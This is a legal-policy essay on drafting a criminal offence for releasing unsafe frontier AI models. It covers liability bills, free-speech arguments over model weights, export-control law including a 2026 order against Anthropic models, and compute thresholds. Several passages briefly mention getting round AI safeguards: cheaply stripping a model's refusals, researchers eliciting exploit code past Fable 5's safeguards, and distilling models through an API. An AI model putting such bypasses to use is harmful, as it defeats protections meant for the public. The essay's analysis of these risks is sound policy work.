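Responsibility lasts longer under the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that the AI safety advocacy group wrote for state legislatures. It creates civil liability, not a crime. A developer that releases weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model or a derived model within five years. Catastrophic harm includes 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. If the stranger's version of M caused such harm four years after release, M's developer would have to pay, even if it had been careful. The bill exempts independent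 hosts, distributors and users.

Criminal law should not copy this rule. Making a company pay for harm it helped to cause can be fair even if the company was not at fault, but it is much harder to justify imprisoning a manager for what a stranger did four years later. The wording would also cause trouble, because the five-year clause applies to a "high-capability AI model", which the bill never properly defines, although it does define a "frontier AI model". The bill's general liability rule has no five-year limit, so lawyers could also dispute whether the special rule for published weights extends or restricts a developer's liability.

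A companion bill on product liability (Future of Life Institute, 2026) more usefully defines a "substantial alteration" as a change by someone else that materially alters a model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that is the proximate cause of the harm. Removing M's refusals would not qualify, because any developer should expect it, but training M on secret weapons research unknown to its developer might. A criminal statute could use this distinction to decide which derivatives count when a jury considers the risk on 1 August.

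### The free-speech objection

A defendant might argue that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) traces the argument to a 1990s dispute. The State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, publish an encryption program and a paper about it. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him because cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations.

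Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. The *Bernstein* panel expressly declined to rule on object code, the string of ones and zeros that a computer runs. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government settled first. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts have cited it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code.

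The most useful case for a drafter is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), about a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the First Amendment applied to the code, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order was content-neutral and affected speech only incidentally. A ban on publishing dangerous weights might survive for the same reason, even if courts treated weights as speech.

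The closest criminal comparison is a New Jersey law that makes it a crime to distribute certain files for 3D-printing guns to unlicensed people. *Third Circuit Rules 3D-Printed Gun Files Are Not Protected Speech* (2026), from the gun-rights news site AmmoLand, reports that in February 2026 the Third Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal of a challenge to the law by Defense Distributed, which publishes such files. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) explains that the court created a five-factor test for whether code is protected speech.

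AmmoLand's headline overstates the result. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint lacked enough detail, and the Third Circuit did not hold that all gun files are unprotected, according to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. The court refused a rehearing in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). A publisher of model weights would probably explain more carefully what its files express.

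None of these cases concerned model weights, which resemble object code more than source code. Rozenshtein points out that even an expert cannot understand a model by reading its billions of numbers. Some safety research needs weights, so a publisher might argue that they deserve protection as scientific data, but Rozenshtein answers that their main use is still to instruct a computer. A publisher could also borrow the reasoning of *Junger*, which called source code an expressive means of exchanging ideas about programming. Rozenshtein quotes the law professor Orin Kerr's criticism that by the same logic a padlock would be speech, because the best way to explain how one works is to hand one over.

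Other lawyers are divided. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, scholars who disagree about the merits of SB 1047 agree that the free-speech criticism is "quite weak". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that the government may need to tailor restrictions on open models to the First Amendment (CDT 2024). The drafter can reduce the risk by prohibiting only the supply of a working copy of the model, so people can still publish papers, source code and test results. The drafter can't copy this crime from federal export rules because they generally exclude published material.

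### Benefits and marginal risk

Publishing weights has benefits. According to AISI, users can run an open model privately, adapt it to their needs and rely on a version that no company can change or withdraw. The open models it tested were also much cheaper than comparable closed ones. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 letter that carried the names of 25 companies and organisations, according to ComplexDiscovery, admits that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it opposes a ban, partly because defenders need capable models too. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells closed models, calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", SiliconANGLE reports, so the serious dispute is about models like M.

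For those models, the main question is marginal risk, the danger that publication adds to what people can already do. This depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and AISI give several estimates:

| Source | What it measured | When | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
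| AISI | Cyber ability | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber ability | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber ability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The cyber figures are the most relevant to M, but they are inexact. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI warned that open models might not match the latest jumps in closed models as quickly. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 later became the strongest open model on cyber tasks, though still well behind the leading American models.

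The statute should compare a model only with weights that people can already download on the day of release. A publisher could argue that punishing a release achieves little if an equally capable open model will probably appear within months, but AISI points out that those months give defenders time to prepare. If the law accepted this argument, almost nobody could be guilty, because another open model is nearly always on the way.

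Existing texts handle this comparison awkwardly. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could get from sources "other than a covered model". Many open models were trained with too little compute to be covered, so their answers could have counted as such a source. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used 5.8 × 10^24 operations, well below the 10^26 threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires a source other than a foundation model, so those answers would not count. Neither exclusion fits M well, because M carries out attacks itself as well as providing information. A better comparison is whether an existing open model can complete the same attacks about as often and as cheaply as M.

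### M's release on 1 August

By 1 August, M's customers have been using the API for three months. The developer might argue that publication adds little risk, especially if its logs show no serious attacks, but those logs cover only people who used M with its filter on and knew the developer could cut them off. The earlier access also makes publication less beneficial, because customers can already use M for ordinary work. They gain mainly privacy, control and perhaps a lower price.

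If the managers approve the upload even though they have read the February results and know that users can remove M's refusals, a prosecutor has a strong case that they acted at least recklessly. Their best defence would be that, on 31 July, another open model could already succeed in about six of the same ten attacks. This defence would not help them if the other model appeared on 10 August instead.

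## What export-control law offers as a template

American export-control law already makes it a crime to give certain software and information to unauthorized recipients, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department applied it to two frontier models. The law has two main sets of rules. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian products with possible military uses. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related information.

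Most exports are legal. The crime is exporting without a licence when the rules require one. Whether they do can depend on the item, the country, the recipient or the intended use. M's developer could therefore export M without a licence and commit no offence, unless a rule or order required one.

### The EAR's definitions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* contains the main definition of an export, and two parts of it matter for AI. The first covers an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States" in any manner, including by email. The second covers releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. If a German engineer studies controlled technology in the developer's California office, the law treats the developer as having exported it to Germany. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to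 Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" excludes citizens and lawful residents, so the engineer would no longer count once she had a green card.

Deemed exports do not include object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The engineer can therefore use a controlled program without causing a deemed export, but the developer may need a licence before letting her read its source code.

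The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* treats technology or source code as "released" when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals it, or when people exchange it orally or in writing. According to the Harvard Law Review, the Bureau said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access. For example, an engineer who has permission to open a folder but never opens it has not received its contents.

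A separate rule covers "access information", such as passwords and decryption keys. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that a company can store unclassified technology on most foreign servers without exporting it, if the technology is encrypted to certain standards. The export happens when the company gives a foreign person the means to read the file. M's developer could keep an encrypted backup of the weights in Ireland on these terms, but would probably need another legal basis to run M there, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them.

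"Technology" is the hardest term to apply to a model. The Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, defines it to include information necessary for the development, production or use of a product, software or other technology. A chip design qualifies because a factory needs it to make the chip. M's weights are necessary for using M, but it is odd to call them information about M when they are most of M. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the EAR's definition has included the word "models" since at least 1996, before regulators had AI models in mind.

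The EAR do not cover most "published" technology and software, meaning material that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. Posting a file on a public website is enough to publish it. The EAR still apply to some published encryption software and to published files that can go straight into a machine to make a gun.

### The arms regulations

ITAR uses the term "technical data" rather than the EAR's "technology". Technical data includes information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defence article, meaning an item on the U.S. Munitions List. It also includes software directly related to such items and classified information about them, but excludes general scientific principles commonly taught in universities and information in the public domain. ITAR probably doesn't cover M, because M is a general-purpose model, but it could cover a version that a contractor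 had trained to guide missiles.

"Release" under ITAR also includes inspection and oral or written exchange, but ITAR is stricter than the EAR about passwords. Under ITAR, a person needs authorisation to give a foreigner a password that can give access to technical data in unencrypted form. The EAR require authorisation only if the sender knows that a release will result. The ITAR rule suits dangerous model weights better, because an outsider may have copied the file by the time anyone can prove that they opened it.

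The two systems also treat nationality differently. Suppose an engineer was born in Iran and is now a Canadian citizen living in California. Under the EAR, a deemed export to her counts as an export to Canada, her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Under ITAR, it counts as an export to every country where she has held citizenship, including Iran.

### Sharing weights and answering requests

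Sending M's weights to a server in Germany is an export on any reading, because the file leaves the country.

It is less certain that letting the German engineer inspect the weights in California is a deemed export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are the actual technology, and according to the Harvard Law Review, access to them is probably a release. But weights also resemble object code, and if a court classed them that way, letting the engineer copy them in California would not be a deemed export, although taking them home to Germany would still be an export. A drafter should name weights expressly and not rely on either category.

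Answering an API request doesn't reveal a model's weights, and for years the Commerce Department's position was that this kind of service was not an export. Latham & Watkins describes three advisory opinions from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. In 2009 the Bureau concluded that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of what its customers produce with it. In 2011 it added that such a company doesn't need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data. In 2014, in the opinion closest to the API case, it found "no export of software" when customers used software in the cloud without downloading it. These opinions answered particular companies' questions and predate modern AI, but a defendant could reasonably claim to have relied on them.

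In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the *Remote Access Security Act*, evidently to close a gap in export-control law. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' access to controlled items over a network. Its sponsors were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting American chips, but its wording is broad enough to cover an AI model. The bill was still pending at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown.

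### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put some model weights on the control list for the first time. It required a licence to export unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies from close allies. M, trained with 1.08 × 10^26 operations, would have been just above the threshold.

Publishing M's weights would have exempted it from the rule. The developer could have needed a licence to send M to one company in Brazil on 31 July, then released it to everyone in Brazil on 1 August without one. This exemption makes some sense in a law meant to protect secrets, since nobody can keep a published file secret, but it makes no sense in a law against dangerous releases.

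Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The Harvard Law Review says the Bureau then did so, while Mayer Brown refers to a policy of not enforcing the rule. The difference would matter in a criminal statute because a rule that officials have stopped enforcing is still law, and a later administration could start enforcing it again.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

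Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export either model to any destination or to any foreign person "wherever located". He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

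Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt their new releases. But it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

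The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said this amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. That is strong evidence that this exploit added little danger, but it comes from the company with the most to lose and doesn't show what else the technique might have got the model to do.

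On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The public version, Fable 5, stayed under export controls. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but it became available again first because Commerce trusted its recipients. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both versions. The Indian Express (2026) reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on future releases.

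### Whether access was an export

Lutnick relied on two powers. One lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has often sent private letters of this kind to companies selling chips to China. Those letters normally concern specific customers, but Lutnick's covered every foreigner in the world.

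Neither power helps unless giving someone access to a model is an export. The Harvard Law Review considers the argument that it is, because a customer can send a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, a practice called distillation. But people can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, and the EAR still exclude object code from deemed exports. This comparison makes Commerce's reading look weak for foreigners inside the United States. It is less decisive for users abroad, because sending object code across the border does count as an export. Even then, Commerce would have to explain what item the user received.

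Rozenshtein suggests a better theory, that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary for, say, developing controlled hacking tools. Sending that answer to Berlin would then be an ordinary export. This theory would support prosecutions over particular answers, but hardly a ban on every answer to every foreigner, since most want help with ordinary tasks. To justify such a ban, Commerce would have to argue that the model's filters were too unreliable to separate controlled answers from the rest. Mayer Brown also observes that Lutnick's letter did not identify any controlled item that the models were necessary for.

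The Harvard Law Review also finds it plausible that Fable 5 was already exempt as "published" software. This seems doubtful, because hundreds of millions of people could use the model but none could copy it or pass it on.

No prosecution tested any of this. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The table applies the competing readings to M, assuming Commerce had required a licence for it.

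| What M's developer does | Commerce's position before June 2026 | The June 2026 reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the weights to Germany | Export | Export |
| Lets a German engineer in California copy the weights | Deemed export, if weights are "technology" | Deemed export |
| Answers an API request from Germany | No export, unless the answer contains controlled technology | Export |
| Answers an API request from an American in New York | No export | No export |
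| Publishes the weights | Outside the rules once published | Probably the same |

### Willfulness in two prosecutions

Under either system, a violation is a crime only if the person acted willfully, and the maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. In export cases, "willfully" means roughly that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, which is more than the *Model Penal Code* usually requires. Commerce can impose civil penalties without proving willfulness.

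*United States v. Roth* (2011) involved deemed exports. John Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to develop plasma devices for drones. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to technical data, and took some of the data to China. The university's export-control officer had warned him. Roth argued that the government had to prove he knew the data were on the Munitions List. The Sixth Circuit upheld his conviction, holding that the government only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful.

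In *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), the defendant tried to send riflescopes to Indonesia without a licence. The scopes needed one only if they had been made to military specifications. The State Department had decided that they had, but never published its ruling. The Seventh Circuit harshly criticised the use of a secret designation first revealed at a criminal trial. It reversed the conviction because the government had not proved that Pulungan knew he needed a licence. He had wrongly believed that an arms embargo on Indonesia was still in force, but the court held that this did not amount to knowing that the scopes required a licence.

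The courts required slightly different knowledge. Pulungan thought he was breaking the law, so he might well have lost under the test in *Roth*. A legislature that uses "willfully" in a deployment crime should say which knowledge it requires.

Either version would protect some managers whom a deployment crime ought to cover. Misunderstanding a statute is ordinarily no defence, but under a willfulness rule a manager might be acquitted because her lawyer had told her that the statute doesn't apply to simulated attacks. A developer could look for a lawyer willing to give that advice.

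A letter like Lutnick's mostly removes this problem for the company that receives it. If Anthropic had left Fable 5 running for foreigners on 13 June, prosecutors would have had excellent evidence that it knew about the licence requirement, though Anthropic could still have argued that access was not an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that an American company might cause a deemed export if a foreign employee used an internal tool that sent requests to a controlled model. But a small customer that had never seen the letter would have had the same defence as Pulungan.

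### What a drafter can borrow

Export-control law is most useful as a template for its treatment of access. A deployment crime could cover giving someone the weights, or a password that would let them copy the weights, wherever the computers are. For APIs, the *Remote Access Security Act* is a better model than the existing definition of "export", because it explicitly covers network access and the people who provide it. The bill defines remote access to include reckless and negligent access, but under the bill this does not lower the mental state needed for a criminal conviction. This sensibly lets a regulator act quickly against a careless company without sending its engineers to prison.

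Export-control law's focus on recipients does not suit a crime of unsafe deployment. Who gets access to a model does affect the danger, but nationality is a poor guide to what someone will do with it. Giving access to a criminal in Ohio who could use the model to attack a hospital would not be an export, while giving access to a Canadian who used it to fix the hospital's software could require a licence.

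Export law also doesn't show how a jury should decide whether a model is unsafe. If Commerce had prosecuted Anthropic for defying the order, the jury would have heard about licences and foreign users. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could write the same exploit might have affected the sentence, but it would have had little bearing on guilt. In a trial for deploying an unsafe model, it could have been central to the defence. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, argues that officials have not settled whether they control a model because it has a dangerous capability or only if it adds to what adversaries can already do. Rep. Sam Liccardo and three colleagues from both parties asked Lutnick in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether other public models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested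 them by the same standard. Export law let Lutnick act before answering, but a criminal court would need the answer before it could convict anyone of releasing an unsafe model.

An AI offense modeled on export-control law must also drop that law's exclusion for published material. The Commerce Department's rule on gun files shows that this is possible. Under that rule, a file that is ready to run in a machine stays controlled even on a public website, but people can still publish general information about how guns work. Model weights are ready to run in much the same way.

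## Using training compute to define a frontier model

A ban on deploying an unsafe frontier model must also define which models count as frontier models. Most current statutes and bills use training compute, and the most common threshold in American law is 10^26 operations. M's developer used an estimated 1.08 × 10^26 operations to train it, only 8 percent above that threshold, so the developer's managers' guilt could depend on how an expert calculated the estimate.

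### The thresholds in current laws and bills

The EU AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's guidelines. Stan reports the same figure for the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill. California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act both use 10^26, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and so does the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

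Some bills also use the cost of computing power to define a frontier model. SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, which would protect some developers from liability, covers a model that meets either condition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would require developers to be able to shut their models down, uses the cost of compute but not the number of operations.

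The last column of the table assumes, as before, that M's computing power cost $150 million.

| Text | Training compute | Cost of compute | Developer's revenue or spending | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | None | None | Far above |
| Sanders and Casar bill (pause) | 10^25 or more | None | None | Far above |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 | None | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | 8 percent above |
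| RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 | None | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | 8 percent above |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 | None | Heavier duties above $50 million in revenue and from $1 billion in AI spending, over three years | 8 percent above |
| SB 1047 | Over 10^26 | And over $100 million | None | 8 percent above on compute |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Over 10^26 | Or over $100 million | None | Above on both |
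| AI Kill Switch Act | None | Over $100 million | At least $500 million a year from the technology | 50 percent above on cost |

Revenue tests spare small companies from paperwork, but they don't suit a crime of releasing a dangerous model. A company with billions from investors and no sales could release M without being covered. The FRONTIER Act also has a spending test, but it covers only developers that meet both tests. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, only revenue from the previous calendar year counts. M had no customers before April, so its sales could not bring the developer under that Act until the following January.

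Cost tests are better because they measure the model rather than the company. M's developer used 35,000 chips for 90 days, or 75.6 million chip-hours, which cost about $151 million at $2 each. An invoice or a market price list can prove most of that.

The difficulty is choosing the price. The AI Kill Switch Act uses the "prevailing market price" of cloud computing, as determined by the Secretary of Homeland Security, but doesn't specify a date. If the price later fell to $1.30 an hour, M's training would cost $98 million, and the law might no longer cover M, even though the model hadn't changed. SB 1047 avoided this by using average prices at the start of training.

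The Illinois bill's wording is looser still. A model qualifies if it "has a compute cost" above $100 million, and that clause doesn't mention training. A prosecutor could try to include the cost of answering customers' requests, while a company that owns its chips could argue that its compute cost was only the electricity.

### Two ways to estimate M's compute

An expert can estimate M's compute from its design. Training data consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computers perform about six operations for every parameter, or weight, that the model uses. M uses 300 billion parameters for each token, and its developer trained it on 60 trillion tokens:

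6 × 300 billion × 60 trillion = 1.08 × 10^26 operations

The European Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If M had 1.5 trillion parameters in total, an expert who put that number into the formula would get 5.4 × 10^26, five times the correct figure.

The other method, multiplying chips by speed and running time, also needs their utilisation, which is the share of their maximum speed that they actually achieved. M's chips could each perform 10^15 operations a second, and the developer's engineers put utilisation at 40 percent:

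35,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7.776 million seconds = about 1.09 × 10^26 operations

The two results agree well, but the second depends heavily on utilisation:

| Utilisation | Estimated operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| 35 percent | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| 40 percent | 1.09 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 45 percent | 1.22 × 10^26 | Yes |

M crosses the threshold at a utilisation of about 37 percent. If the prosecution had only invoices and electricity bills, and its own expert accepted that utilisation could have been anywhere from 35 to 45 percent, the jury would have to acquit, because there would be reasonable doubt about whether M crossed the threshold, which is an element of the crime.

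Better records could remove the doubt. A developer pays for idle chips as well as busy ones, so its engineers usually measure utilisation, and the training files should show the model's parameter count and the number of tokens used to train it. But experts can still disagree. Many chips run faster at lower numerical precision, for example, so an expert who uses the maximum speed for the wrong precision can be wrong by a factor of two. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, discusses the limits of both methods and the need for standard ones.

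None of this would matter if the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, because M would fall below it only if utilisation were under 4 percent. No sensible company would run 35,000 chips that inefficiently for three months.

### What to count

Estimating the main training run is often the easy part. Developers also do a great deal of computing before and after it, and a statute has to specify which of it counts. The European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it lists several exceptions. Suppose a rival company trains a model called N:

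| Work on N | Operations | Counts under the Commission's guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers | 1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, most of it later discarded | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| A failed run whose weights the company deleted | 2 × 10^25 | Probably not |
| Training a larger model whose answers N learned from | 1.5 × 10^26 | No |
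| Safety tests | 1 × 10^24 | No |

N's total is 1.05 × 10^26, just above the American threshold. It would be below the threshold if the company could leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data it later discarded. The Commission counts this compute because the developer had to generate all the samples to find the good ones. This is reasonable, but few defendants would guess it from the words "trained using".

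Whether N's failed run counts is less clear, but it seems not to, because the Commission excludes computing that helps a model only through lessons its developers learned. If the company had restarted from one of that run's checkpoints, the operations up to that checkpoint would count, because N would have inherited the weights.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, leaves the biggest gap in a compute threshold. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the larger model, though the compute used to generate private answers from it probably counts. The gap is smaller when a company distils its own model. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that smaller variants still count as general-purpose models if the larger ones did. That rule would not cover an outsider who used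 M's API to train a copy, and the outsider could stay far below 10^26.

The FRONTIER Act is shorter but vaguer. It counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", but doesn't mention synthetic data, failed runs or distillation. Under a civil law, a regulator could fill these gaps with guidance, but a criminal statute should itself list which compute counts.

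Fine-tuning somebody else's model causes the opposite problem. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York counts the original run together with later modifications. On a literal reading, the stranger who spent $5,000 removing M's refusals has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and is now a frontier developer. Counting M's original compute makes sense for deciding whether the modified model is covered, but much less sense for deciding who must bear a large developer's duties.

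### Drug weights and blood alcohol

Criminal courts already deal with numerical elements. US federal law sets a five-year minimum sentence for trafficking 500 grams or more of a mixture containing cocaine, and since *Alleyne v. United States* (2013) a jury has had to find beyond a reasonable doubt any fact that triggers a minimum sentence. If the defence disputes the weight, a laboratory can weigh the drugs again, but nobody can remeasure the compute used to train M, and most of the evidence of how much was used belongs to the defendant.

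Drug cases also show that whether someone crosses a legal threshold can depend on what the law counts. In *Chapman v. United States* (1991), the defendants sold about 50 milligrams of LSD on sheets of paper. The drug and paper together weighed 5.7 grams, and the minimum sentence applied at one gram or more. The Supreme Court counted the paper's weight because the statute referred to a "mixture or substance" containing the drug.

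When a law sets a numerical threshold, prosecutors often don't have to prove that the defendant knew he had crossed it. In *United States v. Collazo* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that prosecutors must prove that a trafficker knew he had a controlled drug, but not that he knew its type or quantity. Drivers in most American states are guilty at a blood-alcohol level of 0.08 percent even if they believed they were below it. In *Burg v. Municipal Court* (1983), the California Supreme Court rejected the argument that such a limit, then 0.10 percent, was too vague because drivers cannot sense their exact blood-alcohol level. A driver who has drunk a substantial amount knows that he may be close to the limit.

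A manager who approved a $150 million computing bill has a similar warning. It would be fair to convict her without proof that she knew M's exact total, provided the prosecution still had to prove a guilty state of mind about the danger. But the statute has to say that she need not have known the total. Under the *Model Penal Code*, "knowingly" at the start of the clause would normally apply to the number too, and a manager who sincerely believed an estimate of 9.7 × 10^25 would have a defence.

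Leaving out any mental state would be risky, because a court might read one into the statute. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required proof that a gun owner knew his rifle could fire automatically, even though the statute didn't mention knowledge. A drafter should state explicitly that the prosecution need not prove any mental state as to the amount of compute.

### Making the number easier to prove

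The simplest remedy is to make developers keep records. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that providers in the EU must document how they estimated their compute. The European Commission also expects them to record their assumptions and uncertainties. Prosecutors would need the underlying data too, including measured utilisation and token counts. Destroying these records, or never creating them, should be a separate offence, because otherwise a developer close to the threshold would be better off without them.

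A developer's own declaration would be even more useful. The EU already requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission wants providers to estimate their compute before the main run, since they already have to reserve the chips in advance. An American court would generally admit a company's declaration as evidence against it, and M's developer would struggle to persuade a jury that its own figure of 1.08 × 10^26 was wrong.

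Copying the EU's error margin would undermine this. The European Commission accepts an estimate if the provider judges it accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10^25 in good faith when the true total was 1.15 × 10^26. This tolerance is harmless for M under the EU's threshold, which M exceeds tenfold. But M exceeds the American threshold by only 8 percent, so a 30 percent margin could let its developer report a figure below it.

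A drafter could instead require developers to declare the highest training compute total they consider plausible, and use that figure to decide whether the model is a frontier model. Prosecutors would then only have to produce the declaration to establish this. If a developer filed nothing or lied, the statute would need to let prosecutors prove the real total. It should also punish false declarations separately.

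A safety margin could either raise the estimate needed to prosecute or lower the legal threshold. If prosecutors charged only when a model would be above 10^26 even if the true figure were 30 percent below the estimate, they would need an estimate of about 1.43 × 10^26, and M would fall short. A legislature that wanted to cover models estimated at 10^26 could instead set the threshold at 7 × 10^25, which even the lowest hardware estimate for M exceeds. This would cover models smaller than the ones legislators had in mind, but their developers would have little reason to complain, because they would commit a crime only by releasing something unsafe.

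It would be riskier for the statute to tell jurors to presume that a model exceeded 10^26 operations whenever its developer had lost the records. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), a murder case, the trial judge told the jury that the law "presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts". The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction because jurors could have thought that they had to find intent, or that Sandstrom had to disprove it. A mandatory presumption about a model's compute would have the same defect.

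The statute could let jurors draw the conclusion without requiring them to. In *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979), police found two handguns in the open handbag of a 16-year-old girl who was in a car with three men. New York law treated the guns' presence as evidence that everyone in the car possessed them. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the men's convictions because the judge had told jurors they could reject that inference, and because the facts made it more likely than not that the men possessed the guns.

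In M's case, jurors could reasonably infer a large training run from a bill for 75.6 million chip-hours together with the missing logs. Missing logs alone would prove very little, because a small developer might lose them too. Even a valid inference doesn't change the standard of proof, so the jury must still be sure, on all the evidence, that the total exceeded 10^26.

The EU's presumption of systemic risk would also need changing for an American criminal statute. A provider may contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge. That works for administrative duties, but a criminal statute could not presume that a model was unsafe because of its compute and leave the developer to prove otherwise. It could make the amount of compute one element of the crime and require the prosecution to prove danger as a separate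 element.

### Compute as a measure of danger

Critics object, with good evidence, that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 falls below every compute threshold in the table, although Kimi models are among the leading open ones. At the rates of algorithmic progress that Barnett cited, a developer could match M with less than 10^25 operations within one to three years. A model's abilities also depend on what happens after training. M might complete more attacks with better tools or more time, neither of which adds to its training compute.

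Training compute can also overstate how dangerous a model is. The European Commission cites models that only play chess or forecast the weather, which are not general-purpose no matter how much compute their training used. The FRONTIER Act excludes such models by covering only those designed for general use. Illinois's SB 3444 and the AI Kill Switch Act have no such limit, so a weather model that cost more than $100 million to train could fall within either definition.

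A compute threshold can be revised, but it matters whether it can be lowered as well as raised. The European Commission may adjust the EU's threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official in charge could only raise the American one, which would make it even easier for efficient but dangerous models to fall below it. The Act sensibly provides that a new threshold takes effect at least 180 days after publication and applies only to later obligations. A criminal statute needs similar notice before its threshold is lowered, so that a lawful release does not become a crime without warning.

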